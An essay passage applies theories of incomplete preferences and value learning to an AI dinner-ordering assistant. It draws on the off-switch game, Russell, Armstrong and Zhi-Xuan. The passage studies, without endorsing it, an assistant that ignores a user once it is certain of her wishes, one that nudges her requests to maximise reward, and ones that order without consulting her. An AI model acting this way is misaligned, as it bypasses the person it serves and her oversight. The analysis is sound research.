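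Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this defence into a general rule for choosing between plans and proves that the rule also works under uncertainty. The person's preferences do not have to be complete or transitive, but they must not contain a cycle in which she strictly prefers one option to another. The rule therefore protects the diner with the pepperoni, but not the one whose preferences go round from mushroom to pineapple to onion.

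Many researchers assumed that a capable AI system would have to maximize a single utility function to avoid being exploited. Thornley points out that the theorems they cite don't prove this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, is not about exploitation. An assistant can therefore leave gaps in a person's preferences unfilled without becoming easy to exploit, but it still needs something to aim at.

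### Stay uncertain and ask

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a machine that is uncertain what its user wants. It can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let her stop it. Stuart Russell built a general approach on this idea in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do.

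Suppose a curry is worth 10 to the diner if she feels like one and −10 if she doesn't, and going without dinner is worth 0. The assistant can order the curry at once or ask her first. If she says no, it orders nothing.

| What the assistant believes | Orders without asking | Asks, and she never errs | Asks, and she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that she wants curry | 2 | 6 | 5 |
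| Certain that she wants curry | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An assistant that is uncertain what she wants gains by asking, even if she sometimes gives the wrong answer. If it is already certain, it has nothing to gain, and if it also thinks she makes mistakes, it does better by ignoring her. Asking can also annoy her. In the first row, if she never errs but being asked annoys her by more than 4 points, the assistant should order without asking.

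*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a more general version. If the user makes no mistakes, the assistant never does better by bypassing her. If she does make mistakes, it has reason to leave her in charge only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and even then not always. The paper also reports 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned a user's utilities from 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the user. Three versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and differed little from one another. The simulated users were built with utility functions, so the simulations check the mathematics, not how the method would work with people.

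The design works best when the diner knows what she wants and the assistant doesn't. HyperTrace, which keeps several weighted descriptions of a user, shows that a system built on a language model can track this kind of uncertainty. But if she has never thought about whether she'd like durian tonight, there may be no preference for the 60% to describe. She will answer if asked, but her answer might depend on how the question is worded, as it did in the experiments on bets. Asking more questions therefore helps much less when a preference doesn't exist yet than when the assistant just hasn't discovered it.

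Forcing her to choose can also make her look less reliable than she is. Suppose she scores dishes separately for taste and for health:

| | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 8 | 3 |
| Salad | 4 | 8 |

If she has to pick, she weighs the two differently from night to night. Curry beats salad by 6 to 5.6 when taste counts for 60%, but salad wins by 6 to 5.5 when taste counts for half. An assistant that assumes a single utility function will treat this variation as error, and if it is also sure of its own estimate, it will see no point in consulting her. Benavoli and colleagues show that letting her answer "I can't compare these" removes the problem.

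They also call current alignment procedures flawed from the start, because annotators usually have to pick a winner. That is too sweeping, since one answer is clearly better in many comparisons. For the rest, adding a button that lets annotators decline to pick a winner would be an easy improvement.

### Act where her rankings agree

If a person has several rankings, the assistant can act on what those rankings have in common. On Monday the diner ranks the dishes curry, pasta, salad, liver. On Tuesday she ranks them salad, curry, pasta, liver. Curry is above pasta and liver both times, so the assistant can rule out those two whichever ranking she has tonight. The rankings differ on curry and salad, so it asks her which of the two she prefers.

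This halves the menu without deciding whether Monday's or Tuesday's diner counts for more, or comparing how strongly each feels. It suits someone whose tastes rotate through the week, like the professor with three teaching buildings.

However, a new ranking can remove agreement but never add it. If she put liver first on one odd evening, it would stay on the list for good unless the assistant forgot old rankings or gave rare ones less weight. Either remedy brings back the problem of weighing her different selves. Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective, which requires every possible self to approve, has a similar problem when inaction is the only option that passes.

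The assistant also has to look beyond the next step. Suppose it has ordered salad and follows a veto rule, refusing any swap that is worse on one of her rankings. The restaurant offers to change the salad to curry, and anyone with a curry may then swap it for a salad with a free dessert. Tuesday's ranking puts curry below salad, so the assistant refuses and she gets a plain salad, although a salad with dessert is better than that on both rankings. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley agrees that a short-sighted veto rule has this defect but denies that agents with incomplete preferences have to use it. An assistant that compared whole plans, as Petersen recommends, would rule out the plain salad and choose either the curry or the salad with dessert.

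The post also claims more broadly that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that fill in the gaps. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will eat, but it still doesn't prefer hay. A critic in the discussion of Petersen's post answers that the agent's behavior after picking its plan is what matters, and that it then acts just as though it had a complete ranking.

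The critic's point is harmless for a single dinner. If the diner doesn't reply and the assistant picks salad, it may as well go ahead with the order. It becomes a problem if the assistant treats this arbitrary pick as evidence of what she wants and orders salad again the next night. After a month, she may have acquired a taste for salad because of that first arbitrary pick.

### Serve what she would want if she knew more

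In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. If he knew, he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead. Many philosophers have thought that what is good for someone is what he would want for himself if he were fully informed, and an AI system could take this as its target.

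The idea is most convincing when a person lacks an ordinary fact, such as how much oil is in the diner's salad dressing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that AI researchers have built methods for inferring what people would choose if their beliefs were more accurate, and that these methods could in principle also infer what people would want after more reflection.

Being fully informed requires much more than that. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know what all her possible lives are like from the inside, because some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, someone who has tried every way of living can't know how Amish life feels to a person who has never learned about the alternatives. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that anyone who could take in so much would be very different from the person she started as, so it is unclear why her wishes should have authority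 over the original person's life.

A smaller case illustrates Rosati's worry. Suppose a woman has been vegetarian since childhood. A version of her that vividly knew the taste of every meat dish might want steak. Even if the assistant predicted this correctly, it would have little justification for ordering steak for her.

Some of the missing information is about her own future tastes. In the post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Stuart Armstrong imagines someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes he will still want apples. Telling him more about fruit won't correct this, so Armstrong recommends assessing preferences over time rather than at one moment. That helps with tastes that come and go. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's values change permanently, the new preferences may be no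 better informed than the old ones. In that case, this target gives no way to choose between them.

The assistant also can't check whether it was wrong about what an imaginary, better-informed diner would have ordered, whereas it can check a prediction about what the real diner will order tonight.

### Build the target from her meta-preferences

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes starting from the preferences that a person's choices reveal and then correcting them by her own standards. He distinguishes influences she would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry, from qualities she wants her decisions to have, such as consistency over time. An influence counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level of her preferences. If her preferences at different levels conflict, the higher-level preference takes priority.

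Armstrong uses a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser to show why one level of correction isn't enough. Offered apple or blueberry pie, Morgenbesser orders apple. When the waitress tells him there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would want to avoid choosing this way, so they have a meta-preference that options they don't take should make no difference. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake also violates this meta-preference, and sees nothing wrong with doing so. He has a higher-level preference for making an exception. Armstrong stops after allowing for one more level.

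The method handles the decoy effect well for a dinner assistant. If the diner would be annoyed to learn that a worse pasta had swayed her, the assistant can use her own standards to discount the pasta's influence, without needing a theory of which biases are bad.

Letting higher-level preferences override lower-level ones doesn't help when the higher-level preferences conflict with one another. A person may want to stick to her plans and also want to follow her whims, and both are preferences about how to choose. A commenter on Armstrong's post about apples and oranges expects much of people's real inconsistency to occur at this level. It also isn't clear that the higher level should always win. Armstrong says that a desire to stop procrastinating is good, but not if it reduces imagination too much, and he doesn't know how to weigh the two.

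Armstrong suggests that an AI system learn only from behaviour it can't influence, such as what a person did over the past year, so that it can't steer her answers through its choice of questions. This protects her from being talked into something, but the system would serve last year's preferences even if her tastes have changed since. And if an earlier assistant was choosing her dinners that year, it had already influenced the behaviour the new system learns from.

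### Follow standards for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should aim to meet standards that suit their roles, rather than treat one person's preferences as the ultimate target. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, much as a waiter can aim to be a good waiter without a theory of his customer's utility function. He tells her what is in the food, checks before adding anything expensive, and brings what she orders. A good assistant likewise takes its user's preferences into account, but the standards also cover cases where the user has no settled preference or has just changed their mind.

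They also argue that giving an assistant a separate reward function for each kind of request can give it an incentive to influence what people ask for. Suppose a successful pizza order earns 10 points and a week of healthy dinners earns 4. An assistant that maximizes its total reward gains by nudging the diner towards asking for pizza, even if it does everything she asks.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences within each kind of request, but no preferences between different kinds. It would then try to get both the pizza and the meal plan right. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

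Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards, so different systems would have different standards. For a dinner assistant, that might include diners, restaurants, couriers, health authorities and the company that runs the app. These groups may not agree. For example, restaurants would like the assistant to suggest starters, but health authorities would like it not to. A vote could produce a cycle, as it did with the three annotators. Somebody also has to decide who takes part in the negotiation.

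Developers have begun to write standards for their models, but without negotiating them. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should treat users and what should happen when instructions conflict. Outsiders can read and criticize it, but the company decides what it contains, so it falls well short of an agreement. It is still easier to dispute than a reward model that has averaged thousands of judgments.

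### Binding a later self

An assistant can also let the diner settle some conflicts in advance. Philosophers call it resolute choice when someone sticks to a plan she wouldn't choose afresh. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats this as cooperation between a person's successive selves. The earlier self can rule out some of the later one's decisions, or the later self can follow the earlier one's recommendations, perhaps only to a limited extent.

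With resolute choice, the diner decides in advance to refuse all three of the waiter's offers, sticks to that plan, and keeps her mushroom pizza without paying anything. Gustafsson doubts that this is rational, because by the third offer she prefers pineapple and her earlier plan gives her no reason to refuse it. He adds that if she can make herself unable to accept, that is another option, with its own drawbacks, that the original problem didn't include.

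Resolute choice is therefore disputed as a defence of cyclic preferences, but an assistant can make it straightforward in practice by providing the missing option. The diner can tell the assistant before dinner to refuse all swaps, and then it doesn't matter what she thinks of pineapple by the third offer. However, the assistant will also refuse a swap that she would have welcomed for good reasons.

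Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Her instruction would have been better if she had also said when it would expire, what would cancel it early, and how she could withdraw it. For example, she could have said, "No fast food until my blood test in June, unless the doctor clears me sooner. If I try to cancel this, wait until the next morning and ask me again."

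If Alice still wants to cancel at breakfast, an instruction that she can withdraw lets her later self overrule her earlier one. She decides whether to allow this when she writes the instruction, so her earlier self determines how much power the later one will have. A short expiry date limits the damage if she decides badly.

### One dinner request

On Wednesday evening the diner writes, "Get me dinner." The menu has curry, pasta, salad and liver, and the assistant knows her rankings from Monday and Tuesday. She likes salad partly because she thinks it's light, and doesn't know that the restaurant now uses an oily dressing. She has eaten curry three times in the past week, and once said she wished she ate a wider range of food.

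| Design | What the assistant does | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay uncertain and ask | Thinks curry and salad about equally likely to suit her, and asks which she wants | When a question is worth the interruption |
| Act on agreement | Drops pasta and liver, and asks about the other two | Which past rankings still count |
| Serve informed preferences | Predicts that she would reject the salad if she knew about the dressing, and orders curry | What she would want if she knew |
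| Follow meta-preferences | Passes over the curry for the sake of variety, and orders salad | Whether an old remark about variety outweighs tonight's appetite |
| Follow standards for the role | Tells her about the dressing, then asks which dish she wants | Which facts she would want to hear |

Two of the designs order without consulting her, and they order different dishes. Both rely on a guess about what she would endorse, although she could be asked. Telling her about the dressing is easier than predicting how she would react to it, and it avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections because the informed person is then the actual diner, not an imagined one.

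This advantage depends on her being available to answer and having only a few facts to take in. If she is asleep on a train and dinner has to be ready when she arrives, the assistant must guess. It can follow any instructions she left for such cases, or it can rule out the dishes she has reliably ranked below others and pick from the rest, without recording its pick as something she wanted.
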